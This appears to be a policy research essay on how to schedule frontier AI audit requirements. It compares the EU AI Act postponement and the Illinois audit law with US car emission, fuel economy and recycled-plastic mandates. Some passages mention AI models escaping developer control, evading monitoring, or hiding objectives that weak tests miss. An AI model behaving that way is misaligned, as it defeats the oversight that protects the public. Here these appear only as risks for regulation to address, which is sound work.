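The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both rejected the trigger, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs on 18 March. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that both positions called for fixed deadlines. The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The final law turned the Commission's two backstops into ordinary start dates.

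The Commission's draft would have delayed the duties until the standards were ready, up to a limit. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates instead. A Parliament spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service that legislators hoped fixed dates would increase clarity and predictability. According to the law's preamble, the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in time, to ensure legal certainty and avoid further delays. But a preamble does not bind the Commission as an article would, and the duties will start whether or not the standards are ready.

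Businesses disagreed about the trigger. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a research briefing for the Parliament, that SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the start dates linked to the availability of standards and official guidance. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, proposed the two fixed dates that the legislators eventually chose. This may be because large technology companies can work out their own methods of compliance and mainly need a date to plan for, while small companies depend on standards written by others. Two telecommunications groups, Connect Europe and the GSMA, asked for a start one year after the standards were in place, which, taken literally, is a readiness trigger with no latest start date.

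Critics objected to the postponement itself. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was concerned about the later dates, and a coalition of civil society groups and trade unions had called for a halt to any attempt to reopen the AI Act. In the Commission's consultation, NGOs and individual citizens disputed the need to revise the high-risk timeline at all. However, the Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to Niestadt.

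For those critics, fixed dates were in one respect worse than the trigger. Under the Commission's rule, the requirements for standalone systems would have started by 2 December 2027 at the latest, and possibly earlier. If the standards had been ready on 1 December 2026, dropping the trigger would have delayed protection by six months. This loss depends on whether the Commission would have certified readiness early, which may have been unlikely given the widespread delays it had just described.

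Nobody had to set out this trade-off before the vote, because the Commission carried out no separate impact assessment. It said the amendments were technical and there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Niestadt points out that EU guidance calls for an assessment whenever the Commission can choose between policy options. It had such a choice here, since it proposed a trigger and Parliament and the Council chose a fixed date instead.

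### How firm the new dates are

The legislators wanted predictability, but by postponing the duties so late they may have given companies reason to doubt the new deadlines. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for standalone systems were due to start. A company that had spent heavily to be ready on 2 August saw competitors who had waited get another sixteen months. The EU had already extended deadlines for medical devices when too few bodies were available to certify them.

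Fixed dates can also reflect bargaining more than any estimate of capacity. The same law gave companies extra time to mark AI-generated content from systems already on the market. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission and the Council wanted six months, Parliament wanted three, and the negotiators agreed on four. Four months may have been a sensible compromise, but it was not based on a measurement of how long the work would take.

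When the legislators finished in July 2026, the supports were still incomplete, and the European Union described both the standards and the national arrangements for conformity assessment as delayed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for standalone systems begin, to explain how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale. It must publish guidelines for providers of embedded systems by 1 August 2027, which gives those providers a year to prepare. Danish Standards' notice *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the postponement as partly a way to get standards to companies before the duties start. For some of the guidance, the fixed dates allow the same short notice as a late decision would have allowed under the trigger.

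The law tries to increase the number of notified bodies, the conformity assessment bodies that governments have formally designated, by letting them apply once for designation under several product laws. It also lets bodies that already certify products under those laws assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for eighteen months from 27 July 2026. That power ends in late January 2028, about six months before the duties for embedded systems begin. A body that wants to keep assessing AI when demand is likely to be highest will need its full designation by then, and the designation process has been running late.

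The start date also determines which systems are exempt from the new requirements. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before that date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. Each month of postponement exempts more systems. A trigger would have given providers six months' warning to get a first unit onto the market.

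A frontier AI schedule should probably not copy this exemption. A developer could release a model a week before a new audit requirement takes effect and use it for years without the audit. It would be safer to apply the requirement to every model still in use on the start date, perhaps with a few extra months for older ones.

### Illinois sets a date for audits

Illinois has chosen a fixed date for frontier AI audits. Its governor signed Senate Bill 315 in early July 2026. Illinois became the third state with a frontier safety law, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties start a year later.

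The audit duty covers a "large frontier developer". Such a company has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2027 it must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, it must hire an independent auditor every year. Where those two dates differ, the later one applies:

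Audit duty starts = the later of 1 January 2028 and (qualifying date + 90 days)

This resembles the trigger-and-backstop rule but has a different purpose. The Commission's rule took the earlier of two dates to limit delay, and its trigger depended on the state of the whole system. In Illinois, the second date depends on the individual company and gives newcomers time to find an auditor. Suppose a developer has already trained a large enough model and its revenue first passes $500 million during 2027. It qualifies on 1 January 2028, when 2027 becomes the previous year, and the audit duty applies to it from 31 March. A company that qualified in 2026 has until the general date of 1 January 2028. The formula does not depend on how many auditors there are, and the audit provision makes no exception for a developer that cannot find one.

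### What the Illinois auditor examines

The auditor checks whether the developer has met the duties in the same section of the Act. The most important duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how the company manages catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage through, for example, help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The framework must cover the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the security of its model weights and the risks from using its models internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

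Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, so an Illinois audit can find full compliance with a weak framework. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor does not have to conclude that any model is safe. The law resembles California's SB 53 in this respect, but it adds an outside check on whether developers keep their promises.

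Auditors have a legal right, which METR lacks under its voluntary arrangements with developers, to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can restrict how they handle the material, for instance by making them read it on site or limiting their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with appropriate redactions. The state also gets a redacted copy, so the Attorney General may have to enforce the law with less information than the auditor had.

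In Illinois, a developer's duties to follow a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day. An auditor who started work in January 2028 would have very little record of compliance with the Illinois rules to examine, although developers will have had California frameworks for two years. Illinois could have avoided this by starting the framework duty in 2027 and the first audit a year later. This would also have given auditors a year to study published frameworks before their first engagements.

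### Whether accepted auditing standards exist

The Illinois General Assembly requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not define the phrase in the Act. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are an established set of rules for auditing financial statements. They cover matters such as planning an audit, gathering evidence and remaining independent, but not how to judge whether a company has tested adequately for bioweapons capabilities.

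Frontier AI safety does not yet seem to have an equivalent. Firms already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems in general. But the AALs are only a proposal, and loss-of-control risk, as Cotra noted, lacks settled measures. At this stage, the field seems to have competing proposals rather than generally accepted standards.

This gap may matter less in Illinois than it would under a stricter law, because much of the audit involves checking whether the company followed its own procedures, which auditors can already do. It is harder to audit a technical commitment, such as testing whether a model can evade monitoring. One auditor might accept a record that the test took place, another might ask whether the test could have detected evasion, and both could claim to have followed accepted practice.

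Illinois also leaves the first judgment about competence to the developer. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience with people who understand frontier model safety, but the audit provision does not require accreditation or state approval. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Within those limits, a developer can choose the auditor whose reading of the standards suits it best. California's deadline for certifying its own verifiers falls in the same month that Illinois audits begin, so a list of vetted organisations may exist by then, though Illinois developers would not have to use it.

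The penalties may be too small to correct a poor choice. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can enforce the law. A $1 million fine is close to the estimated cost of one AAL-2 audit, and is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. Reputational damage may matter more than the fine, particularly because the company must publish the auditor's findings.

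Illinois does have one conditional rule. The emergency management agency must designate any federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Developers can then comply with Illinois law by meeting the federal requirements. If the conditions no longer hold, the agency must issue updated guidance. The statute lists the criteria the agency must apply, whereas the Commission's draft used only the word "adequate".

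### Comparing the designs

| | Fixed date | Readiness trigger | Trigger with backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | High, if companies believe the date | Low | The latest date is known, the actual one may not be |
| Incentive to prepare | Strong near the date | Weak, since delay postpones the duty | Stronger as the backstop approaches |
| Risk of endless delay | Low, unless the legislature keeps moving the date | High | Low, with the same exception |
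| Who judges readiness | The legislature, in advance | Whoever certifies the condition | The certifier, until the backstop applies |

A readiness trigger on its own is circular, because few people will train as auditors without clients, and companies need not become clients until enough auditors exist. A fixed date solves this because an audit firm can show its investors when demand will begin. Adding a backstop date to the readiness trigger also solves it, though the firm can then show investors only the latest date demand could begin.

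The delay could be long even if everybody acts in good faith. Suppose the regulator has a 30 percent chance of certifying readiness each year, independent of earlier years. The chance that the requirement still does not apply after five years is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. Companies that want to avoid the requirement could lower the annual chance by giving auditors less access or disputing each draft standard. If the annual chance falls to 15 percent, the chance that the requirement still does not apply after five years rises to 44 percent.

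Fixed dates avoid that problem because they don't depend on anything the regulator learns after setting them. But AI capabilities change within months, so a date set two years ahead is likely to be too early or too late. If auditors are ready a year before the date, nobody has to hire them until then. If they need a year longer, companies must meanwhile buy audits that few people can do well. The legislature can amend the date, but as the EU's experience shows, it may finish only days before the deadline and disappoint the companies that prepared.

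A trigger with a backstop uses new information and limits the wait, but it leaves the start date somewhat uncertain. The legislators in Brussels thought this uncertainty was too great. Their objection was reasonable for rules that affect thousands of businesses, many of which would struggle to follow the Commission's progress on technical standards. It is weaker for frontier AI, where the requirement would bind a handful of large companies with legal departments and regular contact with the regulator. Those companies could probably cope with a start date between June and December, especially with six months' warning.

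Who certifies readiness probably matters more for such a schedule than the uncertainty does. A regulator may come under pressure from companies to wait and from politicians to hurry, and the Commission would also have been judging its own guidelines. An accreditor knows the auditors best but may earn fees from them. An independent expert panel would have fewer such interests, though someone must still appoint it. Whoever decides, a countable condition leaves less room for pressure than one that needs interpretation. "Accredited auditors can supply 384 person-months a year and found at least 60 percent of planted defects" is easier to check than "adequate measures are available", even if people will argue about how realistic the defects were.

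The Commission's draft also lacked a deadline for the decision. A better rule would require the certifier to publish a reasoned finding at least one lead time before the backstop. For standalone systems in the EU, that deadline would have been 2 June 2027. If the finding were negative, companies would know that the backstop date applied, and the government would have six months to fill the gaps the certifier had named.

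Different AI requirements call for different designs. A fixed, early date suits a duty to give auditors access to models and records. A trigger with a backstop suits broad audits of a company's safety practices, which are limited mainly by a shortage of trained people. For hidden objectives, which no reliable test can yet detect, the backstop could instead impose a precaution, such as a limit on the tasks a company may give its most capable models without human supervision.

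## Setting the pace: vehicle emission and fuel economy standards

A backstop date commits companies and auditors to a step before anyone knows whether they will be ready for it. Whoever picks the date needs a rough idea of how far a requirement can exceed what people can currently do. American car regulation has tested this on a large scale. In 1970 Congress ordered cuts of about 90 percent in exhaust pollutants within roughly five years. A 1975 law introduced rising fuel economy standards, which still exist, though carmakers are no longer fined for missing them. In 1990 California ordered the largest carmakers to sell electric cars.

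### The 1970 limits on car exhaust

Regulators at first required only what was already on sale. In the 1950s, Los Angeles County supervisor Kenneth Hahn wanted to require emission-control devices on cars sold there. According to the National Research Council, the county's lawyers said such a rule would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until someone had perfected a device and put it on the market. That gave carmakers little reason to perfect one. In 1969 the federal government sued the big Detroit companies for colluding to suppress emission-control technology, ITIF reports. The settlement barred them from filing joint statements with the agencies that set emission standards, according to a timeline from MIT OpenCourseWare.

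Congress reversed the approach in the Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970. Edmund Muskie, their chief Senate sponsor, said the law would ask industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". *Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007) gives the limits in grams per mile and traces the later delays, which the table lists by model year.

| Pollutant | Limit (grams per mile) | Original deadline | When the limit applied | Delay |
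|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 | 5 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 | 6 years |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 | 18 years |

The nitrogen oxide limit took longest because Congress relaxed it to 1.0 gram in 1977. In 1990 Congress ordered a 60 percent cut by 1994, which brought the limit back to about 0.4 gram.

The Act allowed the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a company had tried in good faith to comply and the technology was still not available. In EPA's *Decision of the Administrator on Remand* (1973), the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, described this as his only authority over how the limits applied.

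Ruckelshaus initially refused to grant a suspension. Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester challenged the refusal in the D.C. Circuit in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The court declined to order a suspension but sent the decision back to EPA. According to LexPlug's case summary, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, an agency that refuses relief because it predicts that companies can comply must show that its prediction method is reliable. The duty is heavier when the agency departs from expert findings, or when wrongly refusing relief would do more damage than wrongly granting it.

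That last consideration has a simple form. Let p be the chance that companies cannot meet the limit in time, S the damage if they then have to stop selling cars, and D the harm from an unnecessary year of dirtier exhaust. Refusing has an expected cost of p × S, and granting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D, so refusal is the better choice only when:

p < D / (S + D)

If a shutdown would be nine times as bad as a wasted year, EPA should refuse only when it is more than 90 percent sure that companies can comply.

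In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the delay. According to a later court opinion on Justia, he also set an interim carbon monoxide limit of 15 grams per mile for model year 1975. Since 3.4 grams was a tenth of the former level, cars had been emitting about 34 grams per mile, so the interim limit still required a cut of more than half.

That was enough to bring in the new technology. According to the National Research Council, no new cars had catalytic converters in 1974, and about 81 percent had the first type in 1975. These converters pass exhaust over small amounts of platinum and similar metals, which help turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into less harmful gases. A later type, the three-way catalyst, also removes nitrogen oxides. By 1981, 69 percent of new cars had three-way catalysts, fuel injection or both.

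Pressure for delay continued. The Ford Library's *Clean Air Act Amendments (2)* includes a draft bill to keep the 1975–76 limits through model year 1981. Congress settled on the somewhat shorter delays shown in the table.

A 90 percent cut in five years is about 37 percent a year. The legal limit for hydrocarbons took ten years to fall by 90 percent and the limit for carbon monoxide took eleven, or roughly 20 percent a year. Congress had demanded nearly twice the annual pace it eventually enforced, and the policy still succeeded. One case cannot establish a general ratio, and nobody knows how fast carmakers would have moved if Congress had asked for 20 percent from the start. They might well have asked to delay that schedule too.

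### Why forcing worked as far as it did

The task was more feasible than Muskie made it sound. The National Research Council defines a technology-forcing standard as one that companies could meet with technology already shown to work in experiments or pilot demonstrations, even if it is not ready for widespread sale. The French engineer Eugène Houdry had patented a catalytic converter in the 1950s. The remaining work was to make it durable, cheap and suitable for millions of cars. *Innovation for a Low Carbon Economy* (Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2008) reports that the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave made the same distinction when they warned that "it is not possible to force invention".

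Carmakers also depended on oil companies. Lead in petrol damaged the catalysts' performance, so regulators had to arrange for the sale of unleaded fuel as well. ITIF credits Johnson Matthey, a newcomer to the car-parts business, with introducing the converter at a much lower cost than carmakers had predicted. A regulator who had relied on the carmakers' estimates might have set a much weaker limit.

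Some companies took the threat of enforcement more seriously than others. Kohler and colleagues recount that General Motors and Ford invested heavily in the new controls. Citing *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005), they explain that Chrysler may have invested less because it did not expect EPA to enforce the Act. Congress had left the agency with few options, and shutting down a large carmaker was hard to imagine.

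Chrysler was partly right, since it got the suspension. But EPA later tested 1975 Chryslers that it had approved for sale, found they exceeded the limits and ordered a recall. ELR's *Chrysler Corp. v. EPA* reports that a court upheld the order in 1980. A recall hurts a company without closing it, so it was probably a more believable threat than a ban on sales.

Airbag requirements were easier to delay than emission standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, required automatic crash protection for front seats by July 1973 and for every seat by July 1974, but airbags took nearly twenty years to become compulsory. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) argue that politics and the way the agencies carried out the two policies explain the difference between airbags and catalysts, rather than cost or complexity. Lee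 and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the argument, in which carmakers had more to gain from lobbying NHTSA because it could postpone its own standards, while EPA depended on Congress for any delay beyond the one-year suspension.

Lee and colleagues think this explanation ignores how the technology itself develops. A company can introduce a device long before it works well in mass production, particularly when carmakers and suppliers must develop it together. The objection is fair, and it leaves some doubt about how much of the airbag delay a firmer regulator could have prevented. But a legislature can control how much power each agency has to delay, even though it cannot control how difficult the engineering is.

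### California's electric-car quota

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, required the largest carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, which in practice meant battery electric cars. These had to make up 2 percent of their sales in the state in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. The first deadline was eight years away, a longer lead time than Congress had given for catalysts.

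The extra time did not produce a suitable battery. In 1995 an expert panel told the board that advanced batteries would not be commercially available before about 2000 or 2001. In March 1996 the board cancelled the 1998 and 2001 steps but kept the 10 percent requirement for 2003. In return, carmakers agreed to put some electric cars on the road as demonstrations. The board later changed the 2003 requirement to let very clean petrol cars and hybrids count towards part of it.

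ITIF calls the original quota overreach, and cites an assessment that it led to a decade of lobbying and litigation but little new vehicle development. *Complexity and Anticipatory Socio-Behavioral Assessment of Government Attempts to Induce Clean Technologies*, a law review study of this and two other technology mandates, finds "at best partial success" in all three. That seems about right for the first decade, though the rule kept some carmakers working on electric cars, and the board's willingness to revise it may have helped it survive. By 2025 it had grown into a requirement that would have ended sales of new petrol cars in the state by 2035, with similar effects in 17 other states, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces the Reset of Corporate Average Fuel Economy* (2025). It is hard to say how much California contributed to later progress in electric cars,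 because batteries were also being improved for laptops and phones, and other governments subsidised electric vehicles.

Wallace argues in *Driving Technology* that California's officials made the more specific mistake of failing to distinguish technology-forcing from commercialization-forcing. An exhaust limit obliges a company to make its existing product cleaner, and customers who want a car will buy it with a converter fitted. A sales quota also depends on customers choosing a new kind of product. Electric cars in the 1990s would have been expensive and short-ranged, so even a carmaker that built enough of them might have failed to sell them.

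The board also asked for the battery panel's assessment late, several years after setting the quota and less than three years before the quota's first step. A similar review in 1990 could have shown how far the technology was from a successful pilot, even if it could not have predicted battery progress exactly.

### Fuel economy standards and the end of the fines

The 1975 fuel economy law, a response to the Arab oil embargo, required more gradual improvement. Each carmaker's new passenger cars had to average 18 miles per gallon in model year 1978, rising to 27.5 in 1985. That is an increase of 53 percent over seven years, or about 6 percent a year, and companies could achieve much of it by making cars lighter and engines more efficient.

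Glazer and Lave (1994), in *How Regulations Can Succeed Where Taxes Do Not*, ask why these standards raised fuel economy more than higher petrol prices did. Part of their answer is that a company facing uncertain prices can sensibly delay an investment it cannot undo, such as a new engine plant, which may be wasted money if petrol becomes cheap again. A firm standard reduces the value of waiting because the company must invest anyway.

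When petrol prices fell in the 1980s and buyers returned to larger cars, NHTSA lowered the passenger-car standard to 26 miles per gallon for model years 1986 to 1988 and 26.5 for 1989, then restored it to 27.5 in 1990. From fiscal year 1996 to 2001, Congress did not amend the standard but forbade the agency to spend money on raising it. The standard stayed at 27.5 until 2010.

The law tells NHTSA to choose the "maximum feasible" level for each model year. NHTSA (2022) describes this as a duty to set the highest standard that it determines manufacturers can achieve. The agency must weigh technological feasibility, economic practicability, other vehicle standards and the country's need to conserve energy. Successive administrations have used the same words to reach very different results:

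| Rule | Planned annual increase |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.5 percent, in place of an earlier plan for about 5 percent |
| 2022 | 8 percent in 2024 and 2025, then 10 percent in 2026 |
| Proposal of December 2025 | 0.5 percent from 2022 to 2026, later 0.25 percent |

The Congressional Research Service gives the figures for 2020, and NHTSA those for 2022. The 2022 rule would have raised the standard by about 28 percent in three years, and the 2025 proposal by about 2 percent in four. Cars did not become that much harder to improve between the two, and part of the gap comes from a legal dispute over what NHTSA may consider. In *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), NHTSA argues that the law forbids it to consider electric cars when deciding what is feasible, and that earlier rules wrongly built those cars' very high ratings into the baseline. Whether or not NHTSA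 is right, the "maximum feasible" requirement did little to stop the schedule from going backwards.

Congress removed the fines before the agency had finished weakening the standards. An act signed on 4 July 2025 set the maximum civil penalty for cars and light trucks at $0.00 and left the statute and its rules otherwise in place, as Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties* explains. The effect is easy to see from the way the fines worked:

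Fine = rate × tenths of a mile per gallon below the standard × cars sold

At an illustrative rate of $15 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard, a company that sold a million cars averaging 2 miles per gallon below it would owe 15 × 20 × 1,000,000, or $300 million. If the rate is zero, the company owes no fine, whatever the standard or the shortfall.

According to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025), Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, had paid $190.7 million in fines for model years 2019 and 2020 before the change. NHTSA told carmakers that they would face no fines back to model year 2022, so companies that had spent money to comply in those years got nothing for it.

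The fines had not always been high enough either. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*, some carmakers chose to pay the fines because profits on less efficient vehicles covered them. But without a penalty, a regulation "stops being a regulation", as Aleksandra O'Donovan of the research firm BloombergNEF said in InsideEVs' *Congress Killed The Law That Saved You Money At The Pump*. Even a weak penalty gives a company a reason to come closer to the standard.

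NHTSA finished loosening its fuel economy standards in September 2026. *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) amends them for model years 2022 to 2031, including for cars already on the road. The requirement for 2031 is now an average of about 34.9 miles per gallon, down from a projected 50.4 under the previous rules, according to ABC News' *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over eased vehicle fuel economy rules* (2026). Environmental groups challenged the new rule in court on 2 October. Even if they win, carmakers that miss the stricter standard would pay no federal fine unless Congress restores the penalty.

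NHTSA argues that the old system distorted the market because lenient standards for light trucks encouraged carmakers to replace station wagons with minivans and crossovers, and strict early targets led them to build smaller cars that protected passengers less in crashes. These concerns deserve some weight as reasons to redesign the standard, but they do not explain why a redesigned standard should have no penalty.

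Other vehicle rules did little to offset the change. In June 2025, Congress and the president revoked the federal permission that California needed for its electric-car requirements. California and other states are challenging the revocation in court, according to Sidley. In February 2026, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Carmakers had faced three overlapping sets of rules on fuel use and carbon emissions, and the federal government disabled all three in about eight months.

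### Whether AI evaluation meets the same conditions

The car cases suggest that forcing works best with a known technical route, an outcome regulators can measure, a believable penalty and a limited safety valve.

| | Exhaust limits | California's quota | Fuel economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical route | Catalysts, with unleaded petrol | No affordable battery in the 1990s | Lighter cars and better engines |
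| Measure | Grams per mile | Share of sales | Miles per gallon |
| Penalty | Sales ban or recall | Fines | Fines until 2025 |
| Who could grant delay | EPA for one year, then Congress | The board that wrote the rule | NHTSA and Congress |

California had a clear measure and a penalty, but no workable battery existed, and the early steps of its schedule failed. The fuel economy standards had a good measure and a technical way to comply, but they lost most of their force when the fines disappeared. Neither case proves that any one condition is necessary, but together they make it hard to recommend a schedule that lacks either a technical way to comply or a penalty.

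For frontier AI, the technical route depends on what the auditor has to check. METR's work inside Anthropic is roughly a pilot demonstration of an audit with deep access. Expanding it to cover safety practices at several developers would be difficult, but it would mostly mean scaling up something people have already done. A legislature could reasonably set a deadline for that expansion that requires somewhat more capacity than auditors have now.

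Detecting hidden objectives looks more like the battery problem. The equivalent of a pilot demonstration would be a blind trial in which auditors reliably found planted objectives. Until such trials succeed, a law requiring proof that a model has no hidden objective would be an attempt to force invention. Wallace's distinction suggests that the law could instead require developers to fund trials of new detection methods and supply models for them, without yet requiring any model to pass. An expert panel could review the results before the legislature sets a date for compulsory use, rather than five years afterwards.

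Auditors need access to models and records, just as catalytic converters need unleaded petrol. Setting a date for compulsory audits without an earlier date for access would be like requiring catalytic converters in a country that sold only leaded fuel.

The lack of a settled measure is harder to overcome. A carmaker that could not build a good enough converter could not offer EPA a less sensitive test instead, because the government controlled the test. Companies had to supply test data for each group of similar engines before sale, and regulators could check cars again after owners had driven them. Even so, Volkswagen later programmed diesel cars to recognise official tests. Unlike a carmaker, an AI developer may help to design the missing test, and it may benefit if that test overlooks problems.

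Suppose 5 percent of models have a serious hidden objective. One test catches 60 percent of those models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones. A second test flags 10 percent of all models at random. About 87.5 percent of models would pass the first test and 90 percent would pass the second, so a regulator who saw only the pass rates could hardly tell the useful test from the worthless one. Yet 2.3 percent of the models that passed the first test would have a hidden objective, compared with 5 percent for the second. A law that only required developers to test for hidden objectives could therefore reward the developers with the worst tests.

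A better rule would set a standard for the test before using the test to set a standard for models. The regulator could require a test to find, say, 60 percent of planted objectives while flagging no more than 10 percent of sound models, and later raise the detection requirement to 80 percent. That would give researchers a measurable target, much as grams per mile did for catalyst makers.

Penalties for AI companies need to reflect the chance of detection. If an audit has a 30 percent chance of catching a violation that saves a company $5 million, the fine must exceed $5 million / 0.3, or about $16.7 million, before compliance is cheaper. The maximum in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation. Failing to hire an auditor is much easier to detect, so a smaller fine might be enough to deter it.

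A ban on sales would work less well for AI than for cars. An unapproved car does no harm while it sits in a factory, but a developer can use an unreleased model for its own research, and some of the risks that auditors look for arise inside the company. Halting all use of a leading company's best model may also seem as unlikely as closing Chrysler did. It would be easier to restrict particular internal uses and back the restrictions with fines that rise with revenue and with each month of delay. Putting the amounts in the statute would stop a regulator from quietly reducing them, but not the legislature. State penalties would give some protection against a change in federal policy, though California's experience with cars shows that Congress can remove those too.

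The 1970 suspension clause is a useful model for handling delays. A developer that could not complete an audit on time might receive one six-month extension, provided it had tried seriously to hire auditors and given them prompt access. During the extension it would have to complete a narrower audit, just as carmakers had to meet the interim limit. Only the legislature could grant more time.

The standard for granting the extension need not favour companies as strongly as it did in 1973. The court worried that a wrong refusal might stop car production, while a wrong grant would mean a year of dirtier air. With a frontier model, a wrong refusal might delay a product by months, and a wrong grant might leave a dangerous system in use without an adequate check. If a wrong grant were nine times as harmful as a wrong refusal, then under the same formula the regulator would refuse the extension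 unless it was at least 90 percent sure that the company could not complete the audit in time.

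## Planning for shortfalls: recycled-content and biofuel mandates

An extension of that kind helps a single developer that tried and failed to arrange an audit, but it helps much less when no developer can get one because the auditors or test methods never became available. A schedule should specify in advance who may declare such a shortage and on what evidence, how far the requirement then drops, what companies must do in the meantime, and when the relief ends. Otherwise the regulator has to improvise shortly before the deadline, when the companies that are furthest behind have the most to gain from leniency.

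Mandates for recycled plastic and plant-based fuel have repeatedly run into shortfalls. Under both, the company that must comply depends on another industry to do so. A bottler needs recyclers to produce enough clean plastic, and a refiner needs another company's biofuel plant to work. An AI developer that must hire an auditor is in a similar position.

### California's recycled bottles

*Section 14547* of the California Public Resources Code (2024) requires the plastic in a company's drinks containers to average at least 15 percent recycled material from 2022, 25 percent from 2025 and 50 percent from 2030. Only plastic that consumers have used and discarded counts toward these minimums.

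Since January 2025, the director of CalRecycle, the state's recycling agency, has been able to lower the 25 and 50 percent steps, but cannot raise either above the level in the statute. The director may review the steps once a year, with or without a petition from the industry, and must consider the supply of recycled plastic, the capacity of recycling plants and companies' progress. CalRecycle's *Plastic Minimum Content Standards and Reporting for Beverage Manufacturers* still lists both steps unchanged, so the director has apparently not lowered either.

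A company that falls short owes 20 cents for each missing pound:

Fine = $0.20 × (total plastic × required share − recycled plastic used)

John Lenore and Co. reported 31.8 million pounds of plastic for 2025, none of it recycled. Under a 25 percent recycled-content requirement, its fine would be $0.20 × 31.8 million × 0.25, or about $1.6 million. The agency can reduce a fine if the company submits and carries out a plan to comply, and it must consider whether recycled plastic was hard to get.

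The fine also limits how much a company will pay to comply. If recycled plastic costs 30 cents a pound more than new plastic, a bottler saves 10 cents on each pound it falls short by paying the 20-cent fine instead. When the price difference is more than 20 cents, the requirement works much like a tax on new plastic.

The table shows the recycled share of PET, the clear plastic in most drinks bottles, at five companies. *Most major bottlers upped PCR use in California last year* (Staub, 2025) gives the figures for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 figures are calculated from the pounds reported in CalRecycle's *2025 Beverage Manufacturer and Postconsumer Recycled (PCR) Plastic Usage Report* for Pepsi and Coca-Cola, and in its *2025 Beverage Manufacturer Virgin and Postconsumer Recycled (PCR) Plastic Usage Report* for the other three.

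| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niagara Bottling | 29% | 31% | 32% |
| Pepsi Cola Bottling Group | 30% | 36% | 32% |
| Coca-Cola | 22% | 20% | 28% |
| C.G. Roxane | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| John Lenore | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legal minimum, all plastics | 15% | 15% | 25% |

The 2025 step required no increase from Niagara or Pepsi, which had passed 25 percent two years earlier. It does seem to have led Coca-Cola to raise its recycled share, which had been slipping. Counting all its plastics, as the law does, Coca-Cola reported 25.6 percent, just enough to comply. The 2030 step will be much harder to meet. If Niagara used the same amounts of new and recycled plastic in 2030 as it did in 2025, it would be 27.6 million pounds short and owe about $5.5 million a year.

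Smaller companies did worse from the start. More than 500 brands missed the 15 percent minimum in 2022 or did not report, according to Resource Recycling (2023). California now exempts companies that sell 16 million containers a year or fewer, though they must still report. Other plastics have also lagged. In 2024, recycled material made up 1.6 percent of the HDPE (the plastic used in many milk and juice bottles) and less than 1 percent of the polypropylene in drinks containers.

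Washington State fines companies under a similar law, but not heavily. According to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Twenty-three plastic producers fined a combined $277,000* (2025), the fines for 2024 sales ranged from $194 to $54,868. In November 2026, Resource Recycling reported another round, in which 38 producers owed a combined $246,548, an average of about $6,500. Recycling Today reports that the state has suspended half the fine for companies that agreed to a plan for future compliance. Penalties of that size will do little to reassure a recycler deciding whether to build a plant.

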